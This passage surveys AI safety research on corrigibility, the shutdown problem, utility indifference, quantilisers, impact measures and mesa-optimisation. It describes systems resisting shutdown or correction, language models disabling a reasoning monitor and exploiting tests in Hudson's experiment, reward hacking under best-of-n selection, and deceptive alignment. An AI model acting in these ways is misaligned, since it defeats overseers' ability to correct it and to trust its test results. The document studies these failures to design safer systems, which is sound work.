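The off-switch game theorem assumes that the robot's reasoning about V is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper that MIRI supported, examines what happens when programmers have made a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.

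In Carey's game, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. The system knows these odds and learns about the person's values from their instructions. But in 10% of cases, a sign error makes it rate the −50 outcome as 54. A system with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person values, so it ignores instructions to take the safe one. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, and the game is worth about −1 on average even with the best possible instructions.

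Adding an off switch doesn't help, because a system with the sign error has no incentive to obey it. Carey then considers a system that programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can tell it to take the safe action and order a shutdown if it takes the risky one. This gives 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty version can find a route on which nobody can order the shutdown, it takes that route and the large losses return.

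Carey expects errors in the prior to cause similar trouble. The way a system classifies actions could too. If the system treats shutting down and some other action as the same, it may believe that it is following instructions perfectly while never shutting down. Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on a small piece of code that programmers can verify and that the system has no incentive to bypass, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

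### Corrigibility

MIRI wanted systems to be open to correction as a backup in case value learning went wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and it stays correctable as it modifies itself and builds other systems.

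A system with the wrong objective U has a reason to resist correction. Suppose it discovers that its programmers meant to give it V and now want to replace U. Their plan scores badly under U, because a system that maximises V will usually achieve less of U. The system may therefore do better under U by persuading the programmers that U is already what they intended, or by behaving as they wish until they can no longer correct it.

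Soares and colleagues reject simply adding penalties for deception because, like the patches to Hibbard's machine, these would leave the underlying incentive to deceive in place. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a system that never has the incentive.

To make the question precise, they studied a system with a single button, in what they call the shutdown problem. The system takes an action, its programmers then press the button or don't, and the system takes a final action. Its objective should meet five requirements:

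- The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- It has an incentive to make sure that any systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues U.

The obvious approach of rewarding the system for shutting down runs into problems with the size of the reward. Suppose the system expects 100 units of U if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. It can give up 10 units of U to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows its expected score.

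| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage pressing | Encourage pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |
| Whatever it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button | 100 | 90 | 90 |

A system rewarded for being switched off will interfere to stay on if the reward is too small. If the reward is too large, it will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming. It gains nothing by interfering when the reward exactly equals what it would have expected from staying on.

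### Utility indifference

The last row of the table illustrates utility indifference, a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, who was also an author of the corrigibility paper. Let S be a function that scores how well the system has shut down. The system maximises U if nobody presses the button, and S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where *a* is its first action and

*f*(*a*) = E[U | not pressed, *a*] − E[S | pressed, *a*].

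The first term makes up for the U the system loses by shutting down. The second cancels what the system expects to get from S. The system's expected score is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any U to make a press more or less likely.

They also showed that the technique doesn't meet some of the requirements. Suppose the system is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop safely on a shutdown command would take it a few minutes' work. The system won't do that work, however dangerous the unstoppable machines would be, because if leaving out the command lowers the expected S by 1,000, *f* rises by 1,000 to compensate. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says one aim of this research is a system that wants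 to preserve the switch, even when it modifies itself, and this version doesn't achieve that.

The system also acts as if nobody will press the button. If it gets 10 units of U when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it expects 5 from just watching the coin. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected U, given that nobody presses the button, is 10. The system builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads any more likely. Soares and colleagues warn that a system without access to its own button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press it.

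They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but saw the failure to protect the shutdown command as more fundamental. Carey tried a simpler version of indifference and found it brittle in another way. The system left its button alone if avoiding it meant even a tiny loss, but avoided it for a tiny gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

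Even defining S is difficult. A system that immediately stops controlling its machinery may endanger people nearby, and if it has to dismantle what it has built, part of it must keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues did not solve the shutdown problem, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five objectives in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the safety objectives. In a single round of the off-switch game, the system's best policy is always to wait for the person, even when the person is not fully rational.

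This approach rewards deference directly, so the system asks for approval before every action. The result is only as good as the person's decisions. Nayebi proves that a system can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. The guarantee of benefit holds only if a vigilant person always switches the system off when its action would do more harm than good.

Nayebi also extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps and to systems that have learned the five objectives imperfectly. This theorem's conditions are very restrictive, because they can hold only if the system values a reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of the same reward now. For a ten-step task, the upper limit on the chance of failure is then more than a billion times the ratio of the system's error to its safety margins. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a long task unless the system has learned the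 objectives almost perfectly.

### Removing the preference for staying on

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that a system should have no preference between futures of different lengths. It would prefer a good hour to a bad hour, but not to a good minute, so it would have no reason to give anything up for more time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to behave this way. The agents chose between game lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

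Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game, while an agent that chooses the length at random averages 50.5 coins. A longer run is often better for people as well as for the agent.

Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as its theorists suggest. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a system that cares about people's wishes could generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked, especially since an urgent request is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. The reasoning works if the system's idea of what people want is roughly right, but Carey's faulty system ignored the request.

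### Rewarding the system as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) aims to make almost any objective corrigible without reducing performance. Suppose a robot maximising U expects 10 units if it goes straight to its target and refuses any request to shut down, 9 if it first makes a detour to disable the signal that carries these requests, and 5 if it goes straight to the target and accepts them. The robot refuses. If its designers prevent it from refusing, it makes the detour.

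Hudson's method lets the system refuse requests without losing any U, so it never gains from taking a detour. The method rewards each action by the U it would be expected to produce if the system refused all requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting requests scores 10.1, refusing them scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The system receives this reward when it chooses, before anything happens, and cares only about the reward for its current choice, so it gains nothing by protecting its objective for later.

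Hudson proved that a system with the transformed objective performs the same as one with the original until somebody requests a change. The method needs accurate predictions of what would happen after a refusal, and blocking requests must carry at least a small penalty for the system. To ensure that the system builds only corrigible successors, designers must also know which actions would create incorrigible ones.

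In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to do this. When their instructions told them simply to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning almost disappeared. They still exploited the tests 92% of the time. The change made the models accept correction but did not improve their goal, and Hudson warns that such a system could do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop.

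## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Limiting how hard a system searches for a high U could reduce the harm it does before anyone corrects it. If U is fairly accurate for ordinary plans and badly wrong only for strange ones, a system that rarely picks strange plans may be safe even with a faulty objective.

Taylor and colleagues call this mild optimisation. They want a system to achieve its goal fairly well, with fairly high probability, and then stop spending resources on it. Makers of computer games already do something similar. They want an opponent that challenges the player without crushing them, but that is hard to specify as an objective, so they program the opponent to win and limit how many moves ahead it can search.

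### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions, and Bostrom suggested designing AI systems this way.

Taylor and colleagues give an example in which this fails. A system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and will accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. If the first plan it considers is to make as many paperclips as physically possible, it will adopt that plan, which easily passes. The threshold rules out only low-scoring plans, and extreme plans usually score very high. A satisficer is therefore safe only if it happens to consider a modest plan first, a flaw that Bostrom acknowledges.

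A satisficer might also build a maximiser and hand it the task, since a maximiser would be very likely to meet the threshold. MIRI calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, and it partly motivated a different design.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser in 2015. It needs a base distribution γ, which gives every available action a probability, such as how likely a person in the same position might be to take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected U and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of *q* under γ. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. With *q* = 0.01, it takes a random action from the top 1%. With *q* = 1 it imitates γ, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions with non-zero probability under γ.

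Let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action *a*. For actions above the cut-off, this is γ(*a*)/*q*. For actions below it, Q(*a*) is zero, and an action exactly on the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. So for every action,

Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost of an action in some respect that U ignores, and assume that *c* is never negative. Then

E_Q[*c*] = Σ Q(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ [γ(*a*)/*q*]·*c*(*a*) = E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

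A 10% quantiliser therefore causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as acting according to γ, and a 1% quantiliser at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if the designers don't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose γ covers 1,000 equally likely plans. One of them costs 1,000,000 and also has the highest U, and the rest cost nothing.

| Method | Plans it chooses among | Chance of the costly plan | Expected cost |
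|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate γ | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% quantiliser | 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1% quantiliser | 10 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The 1% quantiliser is a tenth as likely as the maximiser to choose the costly plan, but a hundred times as likely as γ. If that plan is a catastrophe, few people would accept a 10% chance of it, so the bound is useful only if γ is very safe. However, designers don't have to vet the plans one by one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilisation as appealing because it lets designers rely on a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

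### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that the *q*-quantiliser has the highest expected U of any rule for choosing actions that gives the same protection. That protection is an expected cost of at most 1/*q* times that of γ, whatever the cost function turns out to be.

The proof starts by showing that a rule can give each action a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*. If it gave one action more, all the cost might lie in that action, and the rule would break the condition. To get the most U, the rule gives the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantiliser.

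Taylor reached the same design from Goodhart's law. Suppose designers know only that U is accurate on average under γ, with a mean error of at most *k*, and that V is otherwise as bad as it could be. All the error may then lie in the actions that the system favours. A system that always takes one action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under γ could get a V that is 1,000*k* below U. A quantiliser's V can be at most *k*/*q* below its U on average, and for some value of *q* it has the best guarantee available. (If even that guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the system should do nothing.)

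For example, suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 100 under γ, and the mean error is 0.5. The top fraction *q* has an average U of 100 − 50*q*.

| *q* | Average U | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

A moderate amount of optimisation works best, as in Goldilocks' Law, but here designers can calculate the right amount if they know the mean error. The guarantee for a 1% quantiliser is no better than the guarantee for pure imitation.

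Errors are seldom this harmful, and when they are milder, caution leads to worse outcomes. In the earlier example, where V and the error were independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest U out of a million had a V of about 3.4, while a random option from the top 1% by U had a V of only about 1.9.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees a false reward in some states. The agent looks for many states with a high observed reward, then chooses one of them at random. If it finds 100 states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most 5 of them are corrupt, its average true reward is at least 0.855, even if the corrupt states are worth nothing. A maximiser might choose a corrupt state. The method relies on uncorrupted high-reward states outnumbering corrupt ones, but an agent with a delusion box could create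 any number of corrupt ones.

### When U understates V

The cost bound requires that hidden costs are never negative, so U can overstate V but not understate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this requirement. It treats γ as a set of human demonstrations and assumes only that U exceeds V by at most *k* on average in those demonstrations.

| What designers know about V − U for any single action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
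|---|---|
| It has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilise |
| It has a lower limit but no upper limit | Maximise U or imitate the demonstrations |
| It has neither limit | Imitate the demonstrations |

Quantilising can fail in the last case because hidden benefits may have been offsetting hidden harms. Suppose one human action in a hundred does 1,000 units of good that U doesn't record, and another does 1,000 units of unrecorded harm. The two cancel out on average, so γ looks safe. But a 1% quantiliser might choose only the harmful action and do 1,000 units of harm every time. MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which could well be true of human actions, since small decisions sometimes have enormous consequences.

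Imitation keeps good and harm in their original proportions, so it retains its guarantee, but it does no better than the people it copies. Carey also examined systems that maximise a weighted sum of U and similarity to the demonstrations. These usually choose a single best action. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has zero probability under γ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

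### Choosing the base distribution

Taylor and colleagues regard choosing γ as the main difficulty. A random action from the top 1% has to be likely to complete the task, while a random action from γ as a whole has to be safe. These requirements conflict for hard tasks. For example, if γ describes what people ordinarily do, hardly any of the actions drawn from it would cure cancer.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the actions in γ would succeed at the task and a fraction *d* would be disastrous. To succeed reliably, the quantiliser needs a *q* of about *s*, and the chance of disaster can then be as high as *d*/*s*. If one action in a million would succeed and one in a billion would be disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most one in a thousand. If one in ten million would be disastrous, it could be as high as one in ten. A quantiliser is therefore useful for a hard task only if success is far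 more common than disaster among the actions people might take.

A language model trained on human writing is a convenient source for γ. Designers could prompt it to imitate an unusually capable person to make success more likely, but this could also make disasters more likely. An imitation of a brilliant biologist, for example, might invent something very useful that also made it easier to engineer a pandemic. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes another problem with learned imitations. When a predictor is unsure what a trusted person would do in an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to things that person would never do, so staying close to the predictor is a much weaker safeguard than staying close to the person.

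Replacing a human γ with a neutral one would remove much of the protection. According to Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a quantiliser whose γ gives every outcome the same probability tends, for most objectives, to favour whichever course keeps more outcomes open. A system that has shut down can reach few outcomes, so such a quantiliser would usually favour staying on.

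Armstrong suggested making the task easier instead. Designers could cap U at one paperclip and leave steel, tools and a pair of robot arms within the system's reach. People can see that a safe plan would then achieve nearly the maximum U. Many similar plans should do almost as well, so a quantiliser would have plenty of safe options near the top of its ranking.

Quantilisation may also fail to carry over to a system's successors. MIRI notes that a quantiliser won't delegate to a maximiser if that would be bizarre under γ. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or builds new agents. This problem matters most for a system that does AI research, because building a powerful optimiser is an ordinary action if γ describes what AI researchers do.

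### Repeated decisions

The bound weakens quickly when a system quantilises one decision after another. At *q* = 0.1, each choice can be up to 10 times as likely as under γ, so a sequence of six choices can be up to a million times as likely. If people would carry out a certain harmful sequence once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser might do so once in a thousand.

Taylor illustrated this with a system that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the system's trades form the code of a dangerous AI, the computer will launch it. Each trade looks harmless, and if people buy and sell equally often, no trade is more than twice as likely as under γ. But for a sequence of trades, the allowed factor doubles with every trade and exceeds a million after 20.

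The system could instead rank whole plans and quantilise once, which keeps the factor at 10 for all six steps together. It gets less U this way, because it takes a random plan from the top 10% instead of a top-10% choice at every step. It also has to consider in advance how it would respond to whatever happens.

A less demanding remedy works if the harms from different decisions add up. The expected harm from each decision is then at most 1/*q* times its usual level, and so is the total. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended this approach to systems whose actions change the situations they face later. Kosoy assumed that the hidden harm is a sum of penalties for the states the system passes through, and showed that a computer can then find the best policy about as easily as in ordinary optimisation. The assumption fails in the trading example, because the harm comes entirely from the pattern of trades.

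### A maximiser with very little output

One critic argued that quantilisers are nothing new, because for practical purposes a quantiliser is just a maximiser that must describe its strategy in about log₂(1/*q*) bits. On this view, a quantiliser with *q* set to one in a million corresponds to a maximiser with 20 bits of output.

The argument has two halves:

- **The quantiliser does at least as well.** Suppose strategies are more likely under γ when they have short descriptions. The best strategy with an *n*-bit description then makes up at least about 2⁻ⁿ of the total, so a quantiliser with a *q* of that size gets at least as much U.
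- **The maximiser does at least as well.** Imagine a long numbered list of strategies sampled at random from γ. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one of these should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries. The maximiser needs only about *n* bits to give its number.

Both halves leave out a constant number of extra bits. The critic considered quantilisation a failure because people at MIRI had already looked at restricting an AI's outputs and were not satisfied with the approach.

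The equivalence concerns how much U each system gets, not how much harm it does. It also assumes a γ that favours short descriptions. "Walk to a computer and type in this program" may be a short description of a dangerous strategy, but a γ that reflects human behaviour would give it a very low probability, because very few people would type that program. The objection is still a useful warning about very small *q*. When *q* is one in a trillion, a quantiliser has about 40 bits to pick out an unusual action, and its safety depends entirely on whether γ makes dangerous actions rarer than one in a trillion.

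### Carey's experiments

*Quantilization*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey tested an approximate version on three simulated tasks. His quantilisers ranked human demonstrations by U and learned to imitate only the best ones. He compared them with a system that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximised U.

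| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy U | True value V | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | The score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

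In all three tasks, the maximiser got a high U and a low V, and the quantilisers got a higher V. But the quantilisers rarely did better than plain imitation. In Hopper, the 1% quantiliser did substantially better than the imitator, while quantilisers with a larger *q* did about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse.

The theory predicts a different pattern. Quantilising has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three in which V can never exceed U. Carey suggests that practice might differ from theory because the learners have only a sample from γ and copy the chosen demonstrations imperfectly. A shortage of data may have made both problems worse, since the top 1% amounts to about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball.

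The results show that staying near human behaviour prevented these particular failures. They give much less support for choosing the demonstrations with the highest U, which is what distinguishes a quantiliser from an imitator.

### Best-of-*n* sampling and KL penalties

Developers of language models use a method similar to quantilising, called best-of-*n* sampling. A model produces *n* responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response can be picked only if it is among the *n* samples, so its probability is at most *n* times its original probability. The expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most *n*, compared with at most 1/*q* for a quantiliser.

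For the same bound, the quantiliser scores higher on U. The best of 10 random samples ranks at the 91st percentile on average, while a random choice from the top 10% averages the 95th. Developers could approximate a quantiliser by drawing 10,000 responses and choosing one of the top 1,000 at random, but that takes a thousand times as many samples as picking the best of 10.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a reward model that works well until someone optimises against it.

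| Response | Original probability | Reward (U) | True acceptability (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The reward model correctly ranks the first response above the second, so U and V rank ordinary responses in the same order. But it gives its highest score to the third, which is the worst. Best-of-*n* sampling with these numbers has the following results.

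| *n* | Chance of the third response | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A 50% quantiliser does better than any of these. It never picks the second response and picks the third only 4% of the time, which gives an average V of 0.88.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same weakness in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. The paper tests soft selection as one remedy, using 75 candidates. This method gives several high-scoring candidates a chance of being chosen instead of always taking the top one. A setting β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. At β = 0 the robot behaves as it would without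 selection, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. This kind of hedging has reduced reward hacking in language models.

The KL penalty used in RLHF also keeps a system near a base distribution, but KL divergence is an average over all the system's behaviour, so it can stay small while one rare action becomes far more likely. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a tiny divergence was enough to make certain responses a billion times more likely, which a quantiliser would allow only with a *q* of one in a billion. If those responses were catastrophic, the KL penalty would have given almost no protection. A quantiliser limits the largest increase in any action's probability, which also limits the average, keeping its divergence from γ to at most log(1/*q*).

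### Impact measures

Instead of limiting the search, designers could penalise the system for changing the world too much. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has to build a house for a homeless family without demolishing the neighbours' houses for materials. Designers could forbid the demolition, but they can't foresee every side effect, so they want a general measure of impact.

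Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein explored one approach in 2015. The designers choose a few features that summarise the state of the world, and a "null policy" such as doing nothing. The system then maximises

U − λ · D(features under its plan, features under the null policy),

where D measures the distance between the two predicted distributions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One option for D is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth.

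This penalty counts good effects as well as bad ones. Once the house is finished, the owner would normally live there for years, which affects their career and the local economy. The system can therefore reduce its impact by building the house and then preventing the owner from going in. The problem is worse for ambitious tasks such as curing cancer, which are meant to have a huge effect on people's lives.

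Taylor and colleagues suggest separating effects by their causes. The owner's new life follows from the house being there, while the neighbours' losses come from the way the system built it. The penalty could exclude all effects of achieving the goal, but this wouldn't match people's wishes perfectly. It would exclude a later collapse caused by bad design, which also follows from the house being there, but not the money spent on materials, which most owners would accept. The system would still have to ask people about some effects.

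A strong optimiser would also search for ways to score well on the impact penalty. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that uses all its resources, as discreetly as possible, to stop bystanders from noticing it, because being noticed would count as an impact.

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in what the system could achieve instead of changes in the world. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be quite unrelated to the task. For each goal *i*, the system estimates *Aᵢ*(*a*), how well it could pursue that goal after taking action *a*. It then maximises

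U(*a*) − λ · average of |*Aᵢ*(*a*) − *Aᵢ*(nothing)|.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, on which the system could score 10 and 6 if it did nothing. A modest plan with a U of 5 would change these scores to 9 and 6, an average change of 0.5. A plan to take over the local power supply has a U of 8 but would change them to 25 and 2, an average change of 9.5. With λ = 1, the modest plan scores 4.5 and the takeover scores −1.5. Gains count as much as losses, so the penalty discourages the system from acquiring power as well as from breaking things.

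This also helps in the house example. Having the owner live there barely changes what the system could achieve, so the system gains little by locking the door. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes tests in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can easily destroy patterns it doesn't need to touch. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, agents completed their tasks and avoided many of these side effects.

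The feature that leaves the owner alone also leaves a gap in the protection, because a system could ruin someone's life without changing its own abilities and so incur no penalty. Attainable utility preservation therefore works better as a safeguard against a system gaining too much control than as a substitute for concern about human welfare.

### Conservative concepts

A system can also interpret what it has to produce in an extreme way. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system on 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects, then telling it to make screwdrivers. It might make tiny ones, because these are cheaper and still count as screwdrivers under the rule it has learned. People would like it to have a conservative concept, which covers fairly typical screwdrivers and excludes strange borderline cases.

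The simplest rule that separates the examples is likely to be too broad. But the narrowest possible rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers the system has already seen, and since it can't copy any of them perfectly, it would conclude that it can't make screwdrivers at all. Taylor and colleagues consider several ways to find something in between:

- **Make whatever a classifier is most confident about.** This tends to produce objects that fool the classifier. Designers can label such objects correctly and add them to the training data, but the retrained classifier usually has further errors of the same kind.
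- **Train one system to make screwdrivers and another to detect fakes.** Detecting a difference is often much easier than eliminating it. If the maker doesn't have exactly the right shade of paint, the detector will always win.
- **Match only the important features.** A system could compress each example into a short description and make new objects that fit the descriptions. The program that does the compressing may itself accept some very odd objects.
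- **Accept only unambiguous cases.** This relies on ambiguity identification, which is itself an unsolved problem.

It is unclear whether "conservative concept" names a single well-defined thing, but a quantiliser offers one possible definition. Suppose one in a million of the screwdrivers people make is tiny. A 1% quantiliser based on that distribution can make any outcome at most 100 times more likely, so it will make a tiny screwdriver at most one time in ten thousand.

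*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns a similar idea into a practical method for language models. A reward model may be accurate only for typical responses, which leaves best-of-*n* sampling open to reward hacking. The paper's method lowers each response's score according to how uncertain that score is, rather than forcing the choice to stay close to the original model. If one response scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.4 and 0.7, so the method selects the second. The paper compares selection with and without this penalty on mathematics and reasoning problems.

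The penalty works better against unusual responses, such as tiny screwdrivers, than against errors that look ordinary. An unusual response gets a lower score because the reward model's training data contained few like it. A fluent, conventional answer with a mistake in the middle may look just like the correct answers around it, and then there is no uncertainty to subtract from its score.

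## Whether trained systems pursue the objective they are given

The remedies described so far mostly assume that a system pursues the objective its designers chose. A quantiliser ranks actions by U because its designers program it to. Developers of modern AI instead adjust the billions of numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well on U. This selects a network that does well on U in the situations that arise during training, but a network can do that without having U as its goal.

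### Optimisers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard description of this gap. MIRI supported the research, and Scott Garrabrant co-wrote the paper. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is for from what it aims at, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because someone designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it.

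Training is a search of this kind, since it looks for good settings of the network. If the network it finds also runs a search, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. The network's own objective is whichever one training happened to find that produced good scores, and nobody writes it down.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their main illustration. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants do this through fixed responses that selection has tuned. Humans also make plans, so they can do things selection never tried out, such as building computers. But their plans serve their own goals, and some people decide not to have children. MIRI had earlier used contraception to show that understanding a purpose doesn't mean adopting it. Here, the example shows how a search for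 one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One difference is that developers adjust a network's parameters directly, while selection shapes a brain only through genes.

Why would training produce a planner at all? The paper offers a toy model in which training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the remaining options. It can spend them on ready-made responses, which it has to spread over N different kinds of task, or on building a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself on any task. If building that ability costs *f*(*x*), the optimisation that each task receives is

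(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of searching ability costs 10 bits to build.

| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task, all spent on ready-made responses | Bits per task, all spent on search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

In the model, search does better once there are more than ten kinds of task, which suggests that varied training favours search. The model assumes that every kind of task needs a completely different response, so it exaggerates the effect. Hubinger and colleagues add that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze.

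"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) expresses the view that AI systems at the time contained no dangerous mesa-optimisers and that the conditions for producing one were very poorly understood. It also leaves open whether a system needs an internal search to pursue a coherent goal.

### Why a perfect U would not be enough

Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making U match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making a mesa-optimiser's own objective match U. Value specification, as MIRI described it in 2014, was mostly about outer alignment.

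Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second. For example, programmers might want an agent to find the door in a maze, and set its reward U to 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. If every door in training happens to be red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a later maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the red objects. Improving U can't prevent this, because U was already correct.

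A real agent has failed in much the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

Programmers can fix such cases by varying the colour of the doors or the position of the coin, provided they think of it. More variety may not help with what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a different goal but understands U well enough to score highly on it, and does so to get through training with its own goal intact. Soares had already described this behaviour in 2015. A system that knows it is being observed, and that its operators disapprove of its preferences, may pass every test because passing is the only way out of the testing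 environment.

The gap also affects the remedies. The robot in the off-switch game waits for a person because its objective is to maximise V and it is uncertain about V. The proof covers only systems that wait for this reason. Developers could train a network to wait in thousands of similar games, but its good behaviour wouldn't show that it waited for this reason.

### Turner's objection

In 2022, Alexander Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same gap. If training on U doesn't generally produce a system that pursues U, designers may have been wrong to worry about a maximiser that searches for errors in U.

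Turner argues that reward shapes a system without becoming its target. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The agent may later discover that the button causes these changes, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so this knowledge gives it no motive to seize the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of binning rubbish. Turner compares this to a person who avoids cocaine because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

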